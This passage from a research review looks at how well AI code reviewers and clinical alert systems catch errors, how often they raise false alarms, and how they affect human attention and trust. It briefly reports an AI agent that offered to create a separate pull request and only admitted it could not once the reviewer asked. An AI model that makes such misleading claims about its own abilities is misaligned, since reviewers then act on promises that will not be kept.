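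False alarms can also create bugs. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called iabervon argues that a convincing but mistaken comment might lead a developer to break working code. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug and developers fix the 53% that Sashiko finds, or about 27. If Sashiko also made one mistaken comment on each of the 950 correct changes, and about one in 36 of those comments led a developer to add a bug, the new bugs would cancel out the fixes.

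### A larger test of missed bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents CRBugBench, a test made up of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change went into the program, and people had reported the other half afterwards. The AI reviewers saw each project as it stood at the time, without internet access, and nobody told them that there was a bug. They ranked their findings by severity, and a panel of three AI models decided whether any finding matched the known bug.

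Counting its top five findings, the best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, which is its catch rate. Yang and colleagues emphasise the average of the two, 71.9%, but this includes bugs that human reviewers would have caught anyway.

The table shows how several models did on the missed bugs.

| Model | Found in top finding | Found in top three | Found in top five | Findings per review | Cost per review |
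|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 3.2 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 2.5 | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 45.6% | 49.0% | 3.6 | $2.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2% | 55.4% | 64.2% | 6.8 | $3.38 |

Opus 5 came out about five months after Opus 4.6. Part of its lead in the top five comes from listing more findings, but it also did much better when only the first three of them counted.

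A typical Opus 5 review contained about six findings besides the known bug. Yang and colleagues didn't judge whether these were real but unreported bugs, trivial points or mistakes, so CRBugBench, like the Sashiko test, gives no false alarm rate.

Together, people and Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs. By design, the test counts people as finding exactly half. The correlation between human and AI misses (φ) is about 0.17 on the same counts, so people and the AI seem to miss fairly different bugs. The true correlation is probably higher, because the test leaves out bugs that both missed.

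Companies should probably expect AI review to catch a smaller share of the bugs in their own code. On 800 further changes from two large private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later bug fixes, during training.

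The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the author's description and a comment in the code both described what the condition was supposed to do. Sashiko made a similar mistake when it relied on a commit message.

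The AI reviewers also detected a smaller share of problems in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files, so programmers can make AI review more effective by splitting up their work. The AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

### Do more effort or more models help?

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Raising it from low to maximum increased the detection rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, from about 36% to 57% in CRBugBench, but made it 23 times as expensive.

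Changing the instructions was a cheaper way to improve some models. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive list of findings, GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate rose from 49.0% to 54.0%, at slightly lower cost. But Opus 5's fell from 64.2% to 62.4%, perhaps because it already listed many findings.

Combining reviews from different models did not work better than combining several reviews from one model. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its catch rate to 53.6%, while combining reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 52.8%. This is a little surprising, since different models should be less likely to miss the same bugs. However, two of the three models came from OpenAI, and the AI that merged the reviews may have dropped some correct findings.

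CRBugBench rewards a reviewer for finding more bugs but doesn't penalise it for objecting to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested how models judge both faulty and correct code. Five models were given over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked whether each solution met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain their answer and propose a fix, possibly because the request encouraged them to look for faults.

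Jin and Chen used older models, such as GPT-4o, and didn't let them run the code. They suggest checking a model's objection by running the original code and the model's proposed fix through the same tests. If the original passes, the objection deserves less trust.

### Plausible but wrong patches

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models that could run code. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark, but Shen and colleagues used stricter tests and a later recheck to class 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

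The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted and, in brackets, how many of the 35 correct patches it rejected.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% (2) | 47% (2) | 45% (2) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% (2) | 60% (3) | 49% (3) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% (2) | 64% (7) | 51% (4) |

More effort helped all three models, though the improvement for Sonnet could be due to chance. Opus improved very little from medium to high effort. False alarms were fairly rare, but even at high effort, every model accepted nearly half or more of the wrong patches.

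These acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. A single AI model made this judgement, and no person verified it. Without those 32 patches, the remaining 23 were too few to show clearly that high effort was better than low.

Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. A system that acts only on the verdict would let the defect through, while a person who read the comments might stop it.

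Adding a second Claude model would have helped only a little. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches. Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but Opus also rejected 22 of those. Haiku therefore caught only five of the 26 wrong patches that Opus accepted (19%), although it rejected 49% of all the wrong patches.

Knowing the official fix didn't seem to help Opus either. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose official fix it could reproduce completely from memory, compared with 27% for problems whose fix it could reproduce only in part. Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems whose fixes it remembered completely may also have been harder to review.

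Shen works for Trust My Bot, which makes a system that has AI review every change.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Studies of real projects differ widely on how often developers act on AI comments, mainly because they measure different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked as resolved 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from OpenAI's Codex.

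A "resolved" discussion is one that somebody has closed, which a developer can do without changing any code. Some developers make the change but leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions with replies and found that developers had accepted the AI's comment in 114 of them.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure on 300 open-source projects. Among comments that included replacement code, they counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final program moved closer to the suggested code. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The measure misses cases where a comment identified a real bug but the developer fixed it another way.

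AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, and human reviewers made 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,500 from each group, leaving about 73,000 AI suggestions and about 11,000 human suggestions unadopted.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at why developers hadn't adopted AI suggestions, using a sample of 383 that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, the developer had chosen another fix in 24.0%, and the change was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem in 16.4%. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose. An AI reviewer can easily mistake such a choice for a bug if nobody has written down the reason.

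These explanations come from the minority of developers who reply. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, at least 85% of the discussions started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Some unanswered comments may have been false alarms, and others correct warnings that nobody read.

### Why an accepted comment isn't a prevented failure

A developer may accept a comment that only improves a variable's name. Cynthia and colleagues classed 18.1% of the Copilot comments that developers resolved as being about functional defects, meaning something missing or working incorrectly. For Cursor and Codex, the share was about 88%. Even when a comment identifies a real bug, later testing might have caught it, or it might almost never affect a user.

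AI comments can also distract reviewers from other problems. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that experts found, but not the number of serious ones.

The share of changes that developers merge (add to the program) is an even weaker measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of AI-written changes reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. But a good reviewer should stop some changes, so a low merge rate isn't necessarily bad. People may also choose to review the changes they most want to merge.

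Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that poor AI comments led developers to abandon changes. In 59 of 98 abandoned changes, fewer than about a third of the AI comments contained words linked to important problems, such as crashes or security flaws. They didn't score the comments on merged changes, so the study doesn't show whether those comments were better.

A company could test whether AI review prevents failures by adding it to a random half of its code changes and comparing the failures that followed in each half. The closest evidence from everyday work comes from Meta, which didn't assign changes at random.

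### Meta's low-risk changes

Meta uses a system called RADAR to approve some code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it selects them. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting requirements. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. The language model can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code.

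The risk limits depend on whether a person or AI wrote the change. By default, a person's change must be among the 5% that the statistical model scores as safest. For changes written by AI, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for automated tasks with a good record. Some repetitive changes made by fixed rules skip the AI review because Meta has already approved the rules.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's software. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often.

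RADAR was meant to handle changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these comparisons don't show that AI review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues describe how the statistical model might flag the riskiest 10% of changes and include 60% of those that cause incidents. An unflagged change would then be about one-thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one, whoever reviewed it. RADAR usually sets a stricter limit, so selection could explain an even larger difference.

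Meta's counting method may add to the difference. The rates are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't put into the software. Any of these that were never used couldn't cause an incident.

Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues take the low overall rates as a sign that this did no harm, but say the comparison can't establish cause. They don't give separate rates for before and after the limit was relaxed, so an increase in incidents could be hidden in the total.

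RADAR seems to save time. The median review time was 35% shorter than for changes people reviewed, though simple changes would probably go faster with a human reviewer too. Meta could measure the effect on safety by randomly sending some of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and comparing incidents and reversals between the two groups.

### When AI wrote the code

An AI reviewer that checks AI-written code is checking a human decision only if a person has already approved the code, and often nobody has. Research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that many AI-written changes receive no review, and that AI does much of the reviewing that takes place. People often direct the AI making the change instead of examining the code independently.

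One reason is the amount of code. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and significant lines per change roughly doubled. The share of changes that reviewers dealt with within 24 hours fell.

Reviewing AI-written code may take more work than reviewing human-written code. Zhong and colleagues found that review discussions of AI-written code were 11.8% longer. In one discussion, an AI agent offered to put some of its changes into a separate pull request, and only after the reviewer asked for it did the agent say it couldn't create one. Studies reviewed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found mixed evidence on whether developers accept AI-written changes less often than human-written ones.

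An AI reviewer may also share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 discussions in which an AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer was the same agent that had written it. A misunderstanding that led the agent to write a bug could also lead it to approve the bug. A different company's model might help, but Ron and colleagues found that separately written AI programs can still share errors.

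However, a larger share of the alarms may be correct if AI-written code contains more errors. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the AI-written Django patches that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. Opus 5.5, with its detection and false alarm rates at medium effort, would be correct in about 65% of its rejections, compared with about 9% if only 1% of the patches were wrong.

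## What do false alarms do to the people who receive them?

People spend time dismissing false alarms, and after enough of them they may stop reading the correct ones too. A false alarm can also persuade someone to change a correct decision. Much of the evidence on ignored alarms comes from drug alerts in hospitals and clinics, and most of those alerts follow fixed rules instead of using AI.

### Too many alarms, or too few worth reading

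Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload, where a doctor has too many alerts and too little time to work out which ones matter. The other is that the doctor has learned from experience that most alerts are irrelevant and expects the next one to be the same. Any cut in the number of alerts should help with overload, but if doctors have learned that nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, halving the number won't help much unless a larger share of the rest is worth reading.

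Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccination, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

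The first result fits overload, although a heavy workload alone didn't seem to matter. The result for repeated reminders fits both explanations. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a cause of overload because dismissing them takes attention, but a doctor may also have good reason to consider a repeat irrelevant. Clinicians overrode later copies of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Many of those who kept overriding a reminder may have been standing by their earlier decision.

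Ancker and colleagues tested a third explanation, that people respond less to an alert as they get used to seeing it. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule the explanation out, and the researchers cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

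Some doctors ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one doctor described opening a patient's chart for another reason and so dismissing the alerts that appeared. Another reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts weren't useful enough to rely on, so even a correct alert probably wouldn't help that doctor.

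People may also respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct, a habit called probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation for low response rates. Someone who has learned that 29% of alarms are correct would respond to about 29% of them. In the invented pharmacy example, pharmacists had approved 100 wrong prescriptions, and the AI raised 80 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the pharmacists read a random 29% of the alarms and dismissed the rest unread, about 82 wrong decisions would remain instead of 38. This is a poor way to handle alarms that all look alike, because each has the same 29% chance of revealing an error, and if that chance is high enough to justify reading one alarm, it justifies reading them all.

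### How many overrides are mistakes?

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. In the New York records, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, though nurse practitioners accepted them about four times as often as doctors.

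A high override rate can be harmless. If only one alert in 20 matters for the patient, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 95% of them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of one system's alerts were factually correct but many were irrelevant to the patient. A warning about combining two drugs can be true in general but useless for a patient who has taken both safely for years.

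The share of overrides that were wrong matters more than the override rate itself. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, that share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. At the average override rate, about three to more than 70 of every 100 alerts would be wrongly dismissed. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that researchers seldom measure alert fatigue itself. Three of the reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Only one gave alert fatigue a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

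Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug interaction alerts more often than other kinds, even though these alerts didn't have the highest overall override rate. If fatigue were the cause, doctors would probably have dismissed all kinds of alert at similar rates. They may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, clearer warnings could help more than fewer alerts. The researchers propose measuring fatigue as a lasting drop in how often people respond appropriately, compared with a known starting level. Someone would then have to judge which alerts deserved a response.

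How a hospital ranks its alerts also affects what people do with them. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), 96.9% of mandatory alerts led to a prescription being intercepted, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts.

The hospital had downgraded alerts about drugs that didn't match the patient's diagnosis to the reminder level. In the Shanghai test of AI prescription review, such mismatches accounted for 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions. An AI that found every mismatch could have little effect at a hospital that ranks these alerts so low.

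### Filtering alerts with AI

Hospitals can use AI to hide alerts that doctors are likely to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes filters that learn from each prescriber's past responses, and reports that single-site studies found them feasible. But a filter trained this way also copies the prescriber's mistakes. If a doctor habitually ignores warnings about a dangerous drug combination, the filter will learn to hide them.

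Filtering out irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate without making people more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. At the original rate, pharmacists accepted seven of every 100 alerts. Suppose the hospital had removed 50 of the 93 they overrode. The same seven would then be 14% of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86% with no change in the pharmacists' behaviour.

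An evaluation of a filter also needs to count the correct alarms it hides. In the pharmacy example, suppose a filter removes half of the 198 false alarms and eight of the 80 correct ones. The pharmacists then see 171 alarms instead of 278. If they act on 90% of the correct alarms they see, about 40 wrong decisions remain instead of 38. The number stays at 38 if the shorter list leads them to act on about 93%.

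Filters can use facts about the patient instead of the doctor's habits. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined whether patients had already received the drug that triggered an allergy alert. If a patient has tolerated the drug before, the alert is probably false. Such a filter would need to check dates and reactions, because an earlier dose may be why somebody recorded the allergy.

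### Trust after a false objection

Kim and colleagues' pill-checking experiment compared AI advice given from the start with an alarm given after the decision. The 50 pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every fill. An AI error changed the rating by an average of 15.8 points and a correct answer changed it by 3.0, so one error had about as much effect as five correct answers.

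Pharmacists' trust in the AI fell most, by an average of 18 points, when they had accepted a correct fill and the AI wrongly objected. When they saw the same kind of wrong advice from the start, trust fell by 16 points. It fell by 11 when they had wrongly rejected a correct fill and the AI had silently agreed. Kim and colleagues suggest that an error is more noticeable when it contradicts a right decision, and that pharmacists blame the AI less when they have made the same mistake.

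However, the published counts don't match the experiment's design, possibly because two labels are swapped. The results list only 68 cases in which the AI objected to a correct acceptance, which should have been the more common kind, and 769 in which it objected to a correct rejection and so favoured accepting the wrong drug. If the labels are swapped, the 18-point fall in trust followed objections that favoured the wrong drug. Ordinary false alarms would then have reduced trust by only nine points, compared with 13 for the same errors when the advice came first.

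An earlier experiment by the same team partly supports that reading. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) found that 30 pharmacists lost more trust when the AI approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one. False objections reduce trust, but it is unclear which kind reduces it most, or whether an objection after the decision reduces it more than bad advice before it.

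When the AI correctly objected to a pharmacist's wrong decision, trust in it rose only slightly, by less than three points on average. Without the experiment's feedback after each fill, pharmacists would mostly notice the AI's objections, many of them false, and might trust it less than its overall accuracy warrants.

The researchers had chosen photographs that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%. At its usual accuracy, the AI would give about 65 correct answers for every error, so trust would have more time to recover between errors, though a rare error might also be more of a shock. Some loss of trust was reasonable in the experiment, because the AI's 79% accuracy was lower than the 91% pharmacists achieved alone in the earlier experiment.

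The experiment also measured pharmacists' stated trust, not what they did next. A pharmacist who lowers a trust rating by 18 points may still read the next alarm carefully. Kim and colleagues did not test whether falls in trust led to more overrides.

### The dispute among Linux developers

Developers who receive reviews from Sashiko, the AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, disagree about how often its comments are wrong. In March 2026, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, announced that changes would have to wait until the developers had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's reviews. Stoakes (2026), in *mm/huge_memory*, objected that this would let an unreliable tool block changes and would give overworked maintainers more to do.

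In the same discussion, Morton counted the replies to emails that had passed on Sashiko's reviews. The author agreed that changes were needed in 22 cases and disagreed in two, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes added 10 of the unanswered reviews to the total and calculated that 22 of 35 reviews (63%) had at least one valid point, but estimated that only about half of the individual comments were valid.

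Both ways of counting can be accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that Sashiko reviews 100 changes and makes two comments on each, and every comment has an even chance of being right. Both comments will be right in about 25 reviews, only one will be right in about 50, and neither will be right in about 25. Morton would count about 75 useful reviews out of 100, while Stoakes would count about 100 wrong comments out of 200.

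A reviewer can also raise the share of useful reviews just by commenting more. If Sashiko made five comments on each change and only one in five was valid, about 67 of the 100 reviews would still contain at least one valid comment. But developers would spend 100 hours on the 400 invalid ones, at 15 minutes each, compared with 25 hours in the first case.

The real reviews are closer to the first case. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* counted 466 findings in 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or 2.3 per review. In a wider sample of kernel reviews, the same finding almost never came up twice, so repeated reminders like those in New York don't explain the developers' frustration. But 19% of the memory-management reviews with findings also discussed bugs that the author of the change hadn't introduced, and that discussion took up an average of 28% of the text in those reviews.

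The dispute is also about whose time the comments take. Morton thought it would be worth adding less code if that code had fewer bugs. Stoakes replied that the extra work would fall on the people who review the code, partly because Sashiko can raise new points each time it runs. Mike Rapoport, another kernel developer, pointed out that Morton's argument would also justify waiting for a human review, which some changes still did not get.

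Two other maintainers disagreed even more sharply that May. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) estimated that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false alarms. Guenter Roeck estimated that 80% to 90% were correct and trusted Sashiko's reviews more than human ones. Both figures were rough impressions, and the tool may be more accurate in some parts of the kernel than in others. Kozlowski agreed that Sashiko finds bugs but had stopped reading its reviews, and so will also miss its correct warnings.

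The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first tried sending Sashiko's reviews only to a change's author and the maintainer. Theodore Tso (2026) reports that they found the false alarm rate low enough to ask for the reviews on their public mailing list. They still complained that some reported problems were too trivial to fix and that some suggestions for fixing real ones were poor, but he also says Sashiko had found problems that people very familiar with the code had missed.

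False alarms are hard to define in code review. bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, considered counting every comment that doesn't lead to a code change as one. But when two colleagues discuss a comment without changing the code, one of them may still learn something. The AI reviewer Sashiko doesn't learn from a developer's reply, so only the developer can benefit. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, says that working out why a comment is wrong has often been useful, though someone short of time might not agree.

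### When a false alarm changes a right decision

Developers may also believe a wrong comment. Stoakes worries that a newcomer could repeatedly rewrite a change to satisfy mistaken comments, until a human reviewer has to step in. calvinowens admits being confused by some of Sashiko's proposed fixes, even though it had identified a real problem. iabervon warned that convincing false alarms could lead developers to add bugs, but another reader replied that Sashiko had never given a firm report of a bug that wasn't there. These are individual experiences, and none of these developers counted how often a wrong comment had made code worse.

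Breast screening provides counts of false alarms. The table treats every alarm that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis as false, although a few of the dismissed alarms may turn out to have been correct.

| Programme | Who judged the alarm | False alarms | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | One radiologist, then a consensus conference | 2,029 | 337 (17%) |
| Hungary, pilots | Three radiologists | 1,011 | 9 (1%) |
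| Hungary, routine use | One radiologist | 1,175 | 37 (3%) |
| Scotland | Two or three arbiters | 1,334 | 44 (3%) |

German radiologists changed their reading after 873 of the 2,029 false alarms (43%), an even higher rate than the table suggests. The consensus conferences then prevented most of the unnecessary recalls. Radiologists may have changed their readings readily because they knew colleagues would discuss the case before anyone called the woman back.

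The German alerts were also much rarer than the Scottish ones. An alert that appears only for the most suspicious images is more convincing even when wrong, and a radiologist who seldom sees one has less reason to tire of them. Yet harmful reversals affected a smaller share of the women screened in Germany, about 0.13% compared with 0.40% in Scotland. A stricter threshold can therefore make people more likely to accept each false alarm and still reduce the total number of harmful reversals.

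In the experiments by Berger and colleagues, people abandoned a right answer about 20% of the time when the AI disagreed, but not all of them were experts. Kim and colleagues cite a study led by Fogliato in which veterinary radiologists rarely changed their first judgement when they saw the AI's opinion afterwards. Keeping the first judgement protects right decisions but also leaves wrong ones uncorrected. The published results for the 50 pharmacists cover only their trust in the AI, so there is no figure yet for how often they abandoned a right answer.

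## Do people become less careful when AI checks their work?

Knowing that a check will follow doesn't seem to make people much less accurate, although the best tests come from sport and the laboratory, not from hospitals or software companies. Software that examines a case before the person does is a greater concern. Evidence that AI erodes people's skills comes mainly from one study of colonoscopies.

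### Three effects that need different evidence

A pharmacist who knows that software will check every fill may look at the pills less closely. To measure this complacency, researchers have to compare people's decisions before any corrections, both when they expect a check and when they don't.

People may also take the lack of a warning from the software as confirmation that nothing is wrong. Missing a problem because an automated system didn't flag it is one form of automation bias, and following its wrong advice is the other. When the AI checks a case only after the person has decided, the lack of a warning can't affect the original decision, but it can discourage the person from reconsidering. It matters more if people see the AI's result before they decide, as they do with a "normal" tag on a mammogram. The best test would randomly show or hide the AI's verdict and compare how often people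 miss the problems that the AI missed.

To detect skill loss, researchers would have to measure how well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Without that comparison, a change in patients or workload could look like lost skill.

### When people know that a check will follow

The most direct test of complacency comes from professional tennis. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call, which the Hawk-Eye camera system can overturn. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge calls and 589 where they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the ball landed in all the matches, so the researchers could identify wrong calls that nobody challenged.

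Without challenges, officials were wrong about 14% of the time when the ball landed within 10 centimetres of the line. With challenges, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences between matches, but this could be due to chance. The published standard error implies a range from about 2.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher. Even at the upper end, officials would have made only about 4% more errors, whereas the check in the earlier pharmacy example, which catches 30% of errors, stays worthwhile until people make about 20% more errors.

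The officials did start making different mistakes. Before players could challenge calls, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of the time when a ball landed up to two centimetres out. This rose by 8.6 percentage points once challenges were introduced. When a ball landed up to two centimetres in, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials leaned towards "in" to avoid disputes over that decision. The evidence for the shift is weaker when the comparison includes only tournaments with data from both before and after challenges were introduced.

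Radiologists could shift in a similar way. If an AI objects only to "normal" readings, a radiologist who dislikes being contradicted may recall more healthy women. One who relies on the AI to catch mistakes may recall fewer women and fail to recall some who have cancer. A hospital that tracked only the total number of errors could overlook either change.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026, in which an automated system checks an umpire's call if it is challenged. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026 on whether a pitch crossed the strike zone, the area that makes it a strike. If umpires had become careless, they would have been less consistent about pitches near the edge of the zone, but their consistency in 2026 stayed close to its earlier trend. Umpires did move the edge of the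 zone they called towards the one the automated system uses. However, the league changed the official definition of the zone at the same time, so the threat of a challenge may not have been the reason.

Evidence from sport may understate the risk of complacency. Hawk-Eye overturns an official's call in front of a stadium, while an AI may correct a pharmacist in a private message. Tennis officials also couldn't count on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes. Near the line, players' challenges corrected only about a third of the wrong "in" calls and a fifth of the wrong "out" calls. People have more reason to rely on an AI that checks every decision.

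An online experiment suggests that private assessment by AI can affect the quality of people's work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) told some workers that an AI would judge their output and others that people would. Those with an AI judge produced more, but their work was of lower quality than that of workers with human judges who produced the same amount. However, the experiment did not compare AI judging with having no check at all, and the AI graded the work instead of correcting it.

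### Laboratory tests of double-checking

Social loafing is people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether it happens when two people inspect the same images in turn. Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

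The first inspectors, who were in a similar position to a radiologist whose work an AI will check, showed no sign of becoming less careful. In one experiment, the second inspector would not see their marks, and they found an average of 4.5 of the nine targets in each part of the test, compared with 3.6 for people working alone. In the other experiment, they knew that their partner would see their marks. They found 4.4 targets, compared with 3.5 for people working alone, and spent slightly longer on each image. Each group had only about 20 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

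Simultaneous work is riskier. Cymek cites a study of a simulated chemical plant in which two people monitored the same automated system. They eased off so much that, as far as the researchers could tell, they checked no more of its decisions together than one person did alone. This may be a concern when an AI and a human reviewer read the same code change at the same time, as often happens with Linux.

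In Cymek's experiments, the people who inspected first expected a human partner. People might rely more on software than on a person, especially after months of seeing it catch their mistakes. An experiment lasting about an hour can't test that.

### Searching after a robot has searched

People seem to search less well when another inspector has gone first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group received images that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot's marks were correct and complete for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

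Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects (missing 34%), while students working alone found 4.2 (missing 15%). Yet both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about 90% of its area with a small viewing window, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues think the students working after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a hospital couldn't detect the problem by timing its radiologists.

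In this experiment, the software went first and the person checked it, which is the reverse of an AI second review. The experiment more closely resembles the situation of a radiologist reading scans that an AI has already tagged as normal, or a programmer reviewing code after an AI has commented on it.

Shared responsibility may not be the whole explanation either. The students working with the robot had checked 240 images without encountering an unmarked defect, while the others had been finding defects themselves from the start. People often miss things they rarely see, even when they work alone. A reliable AI creates the same difficulty because it leaves very few problems for people to find.

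### The "normal" tag in German screening

In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination that the software Vara MG had tagged as normal and 30 seconds to read one it had left unclassified. The median was 99 seconds for examinations in the software's safety net, which it had scored as highly suspicious.

Radiologists might have read the tagged images quickly anyway, because most of them probably looked plainly normal. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long the same images would have taken to read without the tag. The software also encouraged speed by offering a separate list of tagged examinations that radiologists could read one after another.

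The software also scored the control group's mammograms, so results for tagged examinations can be compared between the groups. The rates in the table are per 10,000 tagged examinations.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (123) | 1,162 (108) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 (5.3) | 86 (8.0) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3) | 25 (2.3) |

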